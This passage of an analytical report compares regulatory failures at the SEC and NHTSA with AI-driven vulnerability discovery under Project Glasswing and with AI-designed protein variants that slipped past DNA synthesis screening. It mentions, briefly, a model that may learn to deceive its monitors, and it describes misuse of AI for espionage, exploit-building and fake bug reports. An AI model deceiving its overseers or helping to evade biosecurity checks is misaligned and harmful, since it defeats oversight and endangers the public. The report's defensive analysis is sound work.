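Several private firms with no power to demand anything from Madoff looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. But Madoff told hesitant clients that the SEC had examined him, and its failure to find fraud persuaded more people to give him money. Markopolos testified that the SEC could have stopped the scheme in 2000, when it was under $7 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House's Madoff probe*. By the time it collapsed, potential losses had reached $50 billion.

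### The ignition switch

GM's ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. NHTSA had noticed that air bags were failing to open but never identified the switch as the cause. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examines why NHTSA missed it.

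NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints from the public in 2014, or about 330 each working day. One employee screened them all and spent roughly half the day on other work, which left about 44 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. About 10% went on to eight more-senior screeners, and the agency had no assurance that anyone would look at the rest again.

The senior screeners had only about four new complaints each per day, but many lacked the training to assess them. Three who handled air bags had never been trained in how the bags work. Another part of the office ran statistical tests on manufacturers' data, and the staff who interpreted the results told the auditors they had no background in statistics.

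Since 2000, US law has allowed NHTSA to require early-warning data from manufacturers, including every claim of death or injury. Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent about 2,000 death and injury reports and 15,600 field reports on the models it later recalled. Manufacturers had to sort problems into 24 categories, although a car may have more than 15,000 parts. One GM employee reported that a knee had knocked the key and stalled the car. GM filed this report under "engine" and a similar one under "electrical". NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records to check their reporting but had never done so. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system".

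NHTSA staff did not read some reports because their software could not open the newer word-processing format that GM began using for most of its documents in 2012. They reviewed only one of 13 field reports that may have concerned the ignition switch, and noticed the software problem only after the recall.

Workload cannot fully explain NHTSA's failure to act, because in 2007 its staff had a report that identified the probable cause. A Wisconsin state trooper had investigated a fatal crash in a Chevrolet Cobalt and concluded that the key had probably turned, which kept the air bags from opening. The trooper had also found five complaints on NHTSA's own website about Cobalt ignition switches turning off while people were driving. GM passed the report to NHTSA that June. Two employees reviewed it, one of them an air bag investigator, but neither recorded the connection between the switch and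 the air bags. NHTSA's crash investigators had already suggested the same cause in April, but the defects office did not read their report.

In November 2007 a panel considered whether to investigate 29 crashes in which GM air bags had failed to open, with four deaths. It decided not to and did not record why. Staff later said the panel had misunderstood when air bags are supposed to open. The panel asked for someone to monitor the problem, but the screener who had that job left in 2008 and nobody took over. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it knew.

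### Whether the reforms worked

Before the Madoff scandal, the SEC received hundreds of thousands of tips a year by phone, post, fax and email, at its headquarters and 11 regional offices (*SEC to revamp whistle-blower process*). Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, made 58 recommendations (International Business Times, *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms*). The agency set up an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and sort the tips (Compliance Week), and in 2010 Congress created a programme that pays whistleblowers.

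In the year to September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Whistleblowers are paid only if their information leads to a successful case, so some tips do reach people who can use them. The number of good tips the agency still dismisses is unknown. A Bloomberg Law investigation found that the programme often ignores its own rules (Holland, *SEC tip line was meant to stop another Madoff. Is it working?*). Whistleblowers' lawyers say that AI is causing a surge of tips (Jarvis, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, 2026), which will make sorting them harder.

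The SEC's total enforcement actions fell from 784 in 2023 to 348 in 2026. The drop is weak evidence of how the agency handles tips, because its leaders say they have chosen to focus on more serious cases. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that the number of actions is not the most informative measure of success (SEC (2026)).

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations in 2015, but it had a poor record of following through. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency still had not carried out a training plan it wrote in response to a 2011 audit.

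Extra staff did not lead to more investigations. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) reports that NHTSA's main defect teams grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021. They opened an average of 17 preliminary investigations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 before. The auditors sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, and 26 had missed their deadlines. Preliminary investigations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617. The average in the 2021 sample was 296 days, but half of those investigations were still open, so the final figure would be higher.

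Other figures are more encouraging. In 2019 NHTSA judged that 43% of complaints needed further review, whereas in 2014 only about 10% got past the first screener. It also oversaw 966 recalls, and the auditors acknowledged that manufacturers often agree to a recall before the agency opens an investigation. In August 2026 NHTSA used 355 incident reports to escalate an inquiry into about 135,000 Fords whose engines could lose power, a step it must take before it can force a recall, according to Reuters' *US says some older Ford cars, SUVs pose unreasonable safety risks* (2026).

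The agency's workforce has since shrunk from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said in July 2025 that his department had not cut any safety-critical employees (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025)). But a team of about seven that worked on self-driving cars had lost three people earlier that year, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. One of the fired engineers said the government's ability to understand the safety of such cars was now "almost nonexistent".

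### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Investigators studied these cases because they ended badly. *Book Review Enemies of Intelligence* (2008), a Lawyers, Guns & Money review of political scientist Richard Betts's book on intelligence agencies, points out that only failures are public. If the SEC had shut Madoff down in 1992, few people would remember his name. NHTSA made a similar point in its reply to the 2015 audit, saying that its small defects office had conducted 1,060 investigations in a decade, resulting in 1,889 recalls.

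Warnings also look clearer once people know which ones were right. In the 1978 essay *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent major failures, because evidence is ambiguous and reforms do not last. He blamed leaders more than analysts, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates. He added that the usual remedies tend to create new problems.

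The GM evidence was more ambiguous than it now appears. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled models over 11 years, or three or four per working day, alongside a couple of hundred a day about other cars. Most did not mention an injury. In 2007 an air bag investigator found that the Cobalt and another GM model had rates of air bag complaints similar to those of comparable cars. Investigating every pattern this weak would have taken up most of the agency's time.

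Because of how these cases were chosen, they cannot show how often regulators fail, but a single clear failure is enough to show that legal authority does not guarantee action. The 2023 audit is less open to this objection because it sampled the agency's investigations instead of starting from a known disaster, and nearly all of those it sampled were late.

The argument that the warnings about Madoff are clear only in hindsight is a weak defence of the SEC, because its staff had already singled them out and opened five inquiries. They did not need to know that he was guilty to see that they should check his trades. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing the trading data would have cost $100,000 in staff time and that catching a fraud would have saved investors $1 billion. The review would then have been worth doing if the chance of fraud was more than one in 10,000. Some private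 firms avoided Madoff, which shows that people could recognise the danger at the time, although the firms needed only a doubt to stay away, whereas the SEC needed proof to bring a case.

The trooper's report is similar evidence against NHTSA, since the trooper made the connection seven years before the recall. Betts's emphasis on leaders doesn't fit this part of the story very well, because the agency's head of enforcement wrote in November 2007 that the air bag proposal "looks like one we want to jump on", but the office below failed to pursue it. Betts's point about reforms withering fits much better, since NHTSA wrote a training plan and didn't use it.

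### How AI differs

An AI regulator may find it harder to check the warnings it receives. Share trades leave records with clearing houses, and investigators can examine a crashed car, but a dangerous ability that appears only in an AI developer's internal tests may leave no trace outside the company.

NHTSA had to find patterns in tens of thousands of complaints from drivers, while an office that receives incident reports from a handful of AI developers may get only a few. One person could read them all carefully but would have few earlier cases to compare them with.

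AI regulators would also have less time to act. Madoff's fraud and GM's switch caused the same kind of harm for years, so the SEC and NHTSA had repeated chances to correct a mistake. Developers replace AI models within months, so a pattern that takes years to emerge would come too late. NHTSA also had a familiar remedy once it understood the fault, because dealers could replace the switch. If a model has learned to deceive the people monitoring it, its developer may not know how to repair it.

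## More reports than repairs: software flaws found by AI

The SEC and NHTSA had the power to act but did not recognise what they had received. Software maintainers usually understand the warnings they receive and need no legal power to act on them, because they can change the code themselves. Since April 2026 their problem has been quantity, because AI models find serious flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and knew of repairs for 629.

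### How a flaw gets repaired

Finders and maintainers normally follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers about the flaw privately, the maintainers write and distribute a repair (a patch), and the details are published only afterwards. If the finder published first, attackers could use the flaw against everyone running the software.

In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025), the lead developer of the free data-transfer tool curl, explains how the project handles reported flaws. Reports arrive through a private website, where only the finder and curl's seven-person security team can read them. Someone replies within an hour on average. The team then spends hours or days testing the claim, and dismisses most reports. If the flaw is real, the team and the finder agree on its severity and work out a patch.

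Disclosure worked as it should in October 2026, when someone reported a flaw that the curl team rated "high", only the third since 2021. The team moved its next release forward by a few weeks and warned users a week ahead. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) withheld all details until the repaired version came out.

Deadlines keep maintainers from delaying action on a report. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first. Published flaws usually get an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where anyone who runs the software can look them up.

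### Ten thousand flaws in a month

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model could exploit flaws as well as find them, and Anthropic kept it from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Some flaws had survived for decades. CalMatters reported that Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators about a flaw that had sat for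 16 years in a line of code in video software, even though automated tests had run that line about five million times.

Outsiders cannot count most of the partners' repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it. The public figures cover a separate effort, in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

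| Stage | Flaws | Share of possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 2% |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Only 1,862 of the reports followed an outside review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for all findings, and warns that these reports may include false alarms. Many confirmed flaws have not been reported to maintainers because Anthropic and its reviewers lack the capacity.

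The share of Anthropic's reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% on 22 May (97 of 1,596, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit) to 12% by November. But the number without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500, because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day while maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported by November. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are wrong or trivial and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly.

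### Arguments over the count

The security company VulnCheck judges the same data much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs out of 37,966 findings and calls this "a staggering failure". Cornelißen explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck also divides by all the possible flaws, most of which nobody had yet reported to a maintainer. The repair rate among reported flaws, one in eight, is a fairer measure but still low. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the tone.

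VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 duplicates it found in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings. Independent discovery does happen, though. VulnCheck had earlier described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that a firm called AISLE reported with a fix well before Anthropic did.

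Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. The low number could equally mean that private reporting worked, since its purpose is to get a flaw patched before attackers learn of it.

The criticism of Anthropic's quality figures is stronger. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total, and the confirmed findings include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Severity ratings are a bigger problem, because they don't help a maintainer decide what to read first if nearly every report looks urgent. In a VulnCheck analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

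In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, finds "something fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. His objection is fair, but Anthropic has partly answered it. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash now and the details once the disclosure period ends, so that anyone can check the details against the earlier record. This should eventually expose any invented findings among these, but it doesn't help anyone judge the thousands that are still secret. The ledger of hashes also has only 7,349 entries, so most of the 37,966 possible flaws have no published hash.

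### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can search code for flaws overnight. Anthropic then has one of six outside firms reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity and write a report. Anthropic calls this human review its main constraint. The software's maintainers must check the report again, because they will be responsible for the change. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

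Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. More than 90% of the 500 largest American companies run on open-source software, but some critical projects have a handful of unpaid maintainers or none, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. "There's no one you can call," says Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat. Companies that own their code do much better at fixing flaws. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software.

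Curl's maintainers have come under more pressure even as the reports have improved. In January 2026 the project ended its cash rewards because people were using AI to invent flaws. That month the team received seven reports within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Over the summer curl stopped handling reports for a month, except from paying customers, so its maintainers could rest (OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях*).

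By October, accurate reports, which take more work, had largely replaced the fake ones. A maintainer can close a fake report and move on, but Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it would betray curl's users. In one bad week that month, curl received about 10 reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. A year earlier, it received three or four a week.

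Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that more people will help to assess the flaws and check the patches. He admits that public reporting does not reduce the work and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below "high" severity, so curl has given up secrecy for most of what it receives. That seems a reasonable trade-off for minor flaws, since an exhausted team might otherwise miss the rare serious one.

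Stenberg says many new curl reports involve combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. He considered rejecting all low-severity reports, but the CVE programme has an appeals process, and someone else could issue the entry. Each entry makes work for the software's users, who have to decide whether it affects them. The catalogue grew by 93,450 entries between January and 9 November, or about 300 a day. Hellekson says large companies already have backlogs of known flaws that they have never fixed.

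Repaired software may still be unsafe. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw in the main version of their code but not in the versions people run (Bressers 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Users then have to install the patch, and Hellekson estimates that the largest American companies take over 40 days to do so for a critical flaw. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that known flaws stay exposed for 87 days (DIGIT 2026, *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds*).

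Attackers need much less time. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council. A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so they will probably have a working attack before slow users install it. Users with old systems are slower still. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that will address decades of neglected maintenance (*Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*).

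### Reports that come with a repair

A maintainer can act faster on a report that includes proof and a proposed patch. For Anthropic's first findings, its own researchers confirmed each flaw and wrote the patches by hand. Its current policy is to include a candidate patch when its tools produce one, and to offer help in finishing it (Anthropic). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says an engineer can verify a flaw right away when the report includes a working exploit. He rates Anthropic's reports as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

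Cornelißen's experience also suggests that careful preparation helps. His small scanning project checks every finding and attaches evidence before contacting anyone. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That fix rate is more than six times Anthropic's, though he is describing his own work, and a project of that size can choose easier targets.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who sign up. Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, found that 11 were genuine but already known or duplicates, and rejected one, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

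curl's results were far worse. Of 34 reports from Anthropic that it made public, the team decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). One project is a small sample, and Stenberg had just said he would turn down more reports of problems that hurt no users. The testers asked mainly whether a bug was real, while curl also asks whether it puts anyone at risk. A model that reads the code can often answer the testers' question, but it may not know how people use the software.

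AI-written patches can also become a burden, because a patch saves time only if someone competent has tested it first. Stenberg says that curl has seen a steep rise in code changes made with AI, some from contributors who do not seem to understand what they have submitted. The project now limits each person to two open proposed changes at a time.

### Money and engineers

In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon's cloud business pledged $12.5 million to help maintainers cope with AI-generated reports (The Daily Perspective's *Big Tech funds rescue for overwhelmed open source maintainers* (2026)). In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security (The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026)). Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but not for a volunteer to take a week off work to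 review them.

Other companies have promised engineers. Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. Chainguard, a software security company, committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to act as "maintainers of last resort" for projects that nobody else maintains. This comes closer to meeting the need for repairs, but Anthropic alone has reported flaws to 680 projects, nearly seven for each of Chainguard's engineers.

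### From 50 days to eight

The UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%*, published in February 2026, reports that a monitoring service has shortened repair times. The service scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies. When it finds a weakness, it alerts the organisation, explains how to fix it and follows the case until the weakness is fixed.

| | Before | With the service |
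|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix domain-related flaws | 50 days | 8 days |
| Median time to fix other flaws | 53 days | 32 days |

Domain-related flaws affect the system that turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use. An attacker who exploits one can send visitors to a fake site. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the service had helped cut the time to fix "identified weaknesses" from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but that figure applies only to domain-related flaws. The time to fix other flaws fell by about 40%.

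Nick Woodcraft, who runs the service, puts much of the improvement down to how his team talks to people. Local councils do not need to understand the domain system, so the team tells them they could lose their websites. Organisations became defensive when the team reported 15 problems at once, so it now reports them gradually and has staff whose only job is to help get them fixed (Palmer (2026), in *How DSIT Protects Thousands of UK Orgs from Cyber Vulnerabilities*).

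Open-source maintainers would probably welcome the same treatment, but the British figures don't show that it would work as well for them. The service mostly looks for known kinds of weakness, and a council can often remove one by changing a setting or installing an existing patch. A maintainer with a newly discovered flaw has to write the patch. The government's figures also predate Glasswing. The service resolves about 400 confirmed flaws a month, while Anthropic's reports grew by more than 600 a month between May and November.

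### Who got the model first

Anthropic initially invited only around 40 organisations to use Mythos Preview, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and the security company CrowdStrike, according to IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026). Other organisations could expect to receive many patches without early access to the model. The Cloud Security Alliance warned in a briefing that security teams would be overwhelmed and that attackers would benefit more than defenders. Some sceptics called the secrecy a marketing strategy.

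Starting with large suppliers made sense because a repair to a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs it, including small firms that could never have run the model. Wider access would also have given more people a chance to misuse or leak the model, and Anthropic had already caught a state-backed group using an earlier one for espionage.

This reasoning works less well for organisations that run their own software. A partner bank could search its private systems for flaws, while a bank outside the programme had to wait, and its suppliers' patches would not fix code it had written itself. One partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Governments had uneven access too. British officials used frontier models in internal hackathons to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, all of which have since been patched. The EU's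 cybersecurity agency did not get to test a Mythos model until September.

How much the outsiders lost depends on how much better Mythos was than the models they could already use. Schneier denies that it was better at finding flaws. Guru told the California legislators that most of the benefit does not require the most powerful model. The state's security centre had found 40 flaws with Anthropic's standard models. Mozilla's tenfold increase suggests a larger advantage, although Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla spent the same effort on both searches.

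Anthropic has since widened access. About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined Glasswing. In June, the company publicly released a version with safeguards and began offering credits and training to state and local governments. Since August, business customers have been able to get their code scanned by the stronger Mythos 5, though they receive its findings and can't use the model directly.

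Small open-source projects gain least from this because they lack people to write and check repairs. OSS Scanner gives priority to established projects that matter to infrastructure, and Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time for more. The restriction is sensible, since more reports would overwhelm a maintainer who is already struggling. But it leaves out projects run by one tired volunteer, even though their code may contain just as many flaws and attackers can scan it without permission.

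## A warning that led to a repair: AI protein design and DNA screening

In October 2023, two Microsoft researchers discovered that AI tools could weaken the software that companies making DNA to order use to catch dangerous requests. The companies had only this one warning to deal with, while software maintainers in 2026 had more than they could handle. The researchers told suppliers privately, and the main screening programs had a first repair within about two weeks. Deciding how much to tell everyone else took at least another year and a half.

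### A flaw in the screening

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and DNA carries the instructions for making them. A scientist who wants to study a protein can order the DNA for it online and receive it within days. Responsible suppliers use software to screen orders for DNA linked to toxins and dangerous viruses. Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software flags an order, staff look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

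Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer on his team, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used free protein design tools, like those scientists use to develop medicines, to generate thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. DNA screening at two major suppliers missed up to 100% of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. A later, larger test covered about 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins (Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*).

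The researchers worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that making them would be an important check but might break the treaties against biological weapons, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins instead, suggested that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past the repaired software.

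### Whom the researchers told

Horvitz and Wittmann finished an internal report on 27 October 2023. According to Microsoft, they first approached the leaders of two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the number of suppliers at four. Twist's chief executive put Horvitz in touch with James Diggans, who had set up the company's biosecurity programme.

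Horvitz also showed the report to a few trusted contacts in government, including biosecurity staff at the White House science office. Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's biosecurity lead, read it at the workshop and told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this." One White House official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a software term for a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.

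Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security executives and used coordinated disclosure, as they would for a software flaw. The group grew to include three makers of screening software, a university researcher and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

Each person added made a leak more likely, so the group needed a rule for whom to admit. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the group considered people close enough to the problem to be worth including if they had the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours. The rule is good because telling such people adds little to the danger, and they are the most likely to help with a repair.

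| When | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Suppliers' leaders, a few workshop participants and White House staff |
| Over the following months | Makers of screening software and other partners |
| About July 2024 | Suppliers worldwide, through their industry group |
| December 2024 | The public, from a preprint with many details left out |
| October 2025 | The public, from a fuller paper in *Science* |

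### Two weeks, then ten months

Wittmann told a Microsoft Research podcast that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work. Both accounts can be true, because the first patch showed only that the software could be changed to catch altered ricin. To find out whether the repair worked for other proteins, the team then added 61 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Horvitz and Wittmann played the attacker, the software makers adjusted their programs, and the team tested them again.

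When the team was satisfied, it told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' industry group, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. Diggans, who chairs the consortium, recalls that the members were grateful to hear about the problem and the solution together.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that, after the repairs, the programs caught an average of 97% of the altered versions that computer predictions rated more likely to work. This figure can't be directly compared with the first result, in which nothing was detected, because the first test covered ricin at two suppliers and the second averaged several programs over 72 proteins. Before the repairs, some programs in the larger test flagged barely any of the versions most likely to work, while others did much better.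 The weakest programs improved a lot, and the rest improved less.

The ten months of secrecy also carried a risk, because a supplier that was outside the group and relied on its own software may have gone without a repair until July 2024. Diggans thinks hardly anyone tries to buy DNA to do harm, and says Twist has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. This is somewhat reassuring, though the count leaves out any suspicious orders the software missed.

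### Who may see the data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The team had spent most of the previous two years deciding what to include. Some of the experts and officials they consulted argued that nobody can build defences against a danger they are not allowed to study. Others thought an engineered virus could do so much damage that researchers should never share such information. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, and that the reviewers asked for the details the team had withheld.

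The team proposed that IBBIS keep the sensitive material and decide who may see it. If they had published only a warning and withheld the rest, other scientists could not have checked the results or used the data to improve screening. Another group had taken that approach a few years earlier, after using AI to propose thousands of possible nerve agents.

A researcher applies to IBBIS for access to the material, giving proof of identity, an affiliation and an intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and if it approves, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. The material falls into three tiers: the altered sequences, the same sequences with their screening results, and the computer code. The team assessed how much easier each item would make an attack, compared with tools already in public use. This let them publish much that the preprint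 had left out.

Tessa Alexanian, a co-author who was then IBBIS's technical lead, said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for asking should get access. IBBIS gives reasons when it refuses a request, and applicants can dispute the decision. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules also provide for releasing material once it is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

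Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted such an arrangement. The arrangement is better than leaving the authors to decide who may check their work, but IBBIS is not fully independent of them. One of its staff co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, pays for the scheme. If an approved researcher's copy leaks, a committee can do little beyond enforcing the agreement.

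The idea of controlling access has begun to spread. IBBIS also controls access to the data from a July 2026 follow-up study. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes tiers of access for the AI tools themselves. Tiers would be harder to apply to tools that people can already download.

### Why the suppliers could act

A few companies write the screening software, and more than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries belong to the consortium, so Horvitz did not have to reach every laboratory that might receive dangerous DNA or everyone who might design it. The recipients of the warning also had the right expertise. Diggans has a doctorate in computational biology and had worked on defence against biological weapons. Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies writes one of the programs, ran 10,000 of the altered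 sequences through it, found that it flagged almost none of them, and worked out why.

The suppliers and software makers could then update their screening without asking a government or an AI developer for permission. No one could recall the design tools, since anyone can download them, but a design is harmless until someone makes the protein, which usually requires buying DNA.

Microsoft's researchers described the problem to the companies and gave them thousands of test cases, so the companies could measure whether each change helped. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that the defenders succeeded because they had an early warning and something to test against. It cautions that judging the biological risks of an AI model may take weeks or months, so future warnings may not lead to a patch as quickly.

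The consortium had existed since 2010, and its members were used to cooperating on security even though they compete for customers. They had built a shared database of dangerous sequences because governments' lists of controlled toxins and pathogens don't specify which sequences to look for. Without the consortium, the team would have had to find the right person at each supplier and persuade them to keep quiet.

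It also helped that nobody had much reason to hide the problem. The flaw was in other companies' software, so Microsoft could report it without admitting a fault of its own, and the suppliers had a chance to fix it before anyone could blame them for an attack.

### A harder test

Diggans wanted the study repeated every six months because the design tools it used were already two years old when it came out. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four repaired programs on a harder version of the task. Two performed adequately without changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

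The programs still differed widely. On one of the hardest settings, their scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 means every verdict is right and 0 is no better than guessing. The test also started from sequences that at least three of the four programs had caught in the original study. It therefore measures how well the repairs work under harder conditions, but it doesn't cover most of the 3% that got through before.

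Wittmann and colleagues expect today's screening programs to become less effective as design tools improve. Screening would then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does, and no software for this is ready for use. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn that AI agents may already have made many screening procedures inadequate unless they are patched further. They work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that Alexanian joined in November to run its DNA security programme.

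### Suppliers that do not screen

The repair offers protection only where suppliers use it, and Gammack calls the present arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means refusing a sale, so a company that skips it may win business from those that screen.

Suppose that a share $c$ of suppliers screen their orders and that their software catches a share $d$ of the dangerous ones. If a malicious buyer picks a supplier at random, the chance of catching the order is

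$$P = c \times d$$

If 80% of suppliers screen and their software catches 97%, $P$ is about 78%. Perfect software would raise it only to 80%, but it would reach 97% if every supplier used the existing software. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes 80% coverage as roughly the minimum for reducing the risk meaningfully, as long as outsiders can't tell which suppliers screen.

Suppliers that do screen may still fill risky orders. In May 2024, while the Microsoft team was working in secret, Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 companies had been willing to fill orders meant to test their safeguards. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that the consortium called the test misleading, because its members had screened correctly and knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories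 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reply has some merit, since screening is supposed to look for known customers with a good reason to buy. But it means that the safeguard depended on the customer's reputation, which better software does not check.

### New American rules

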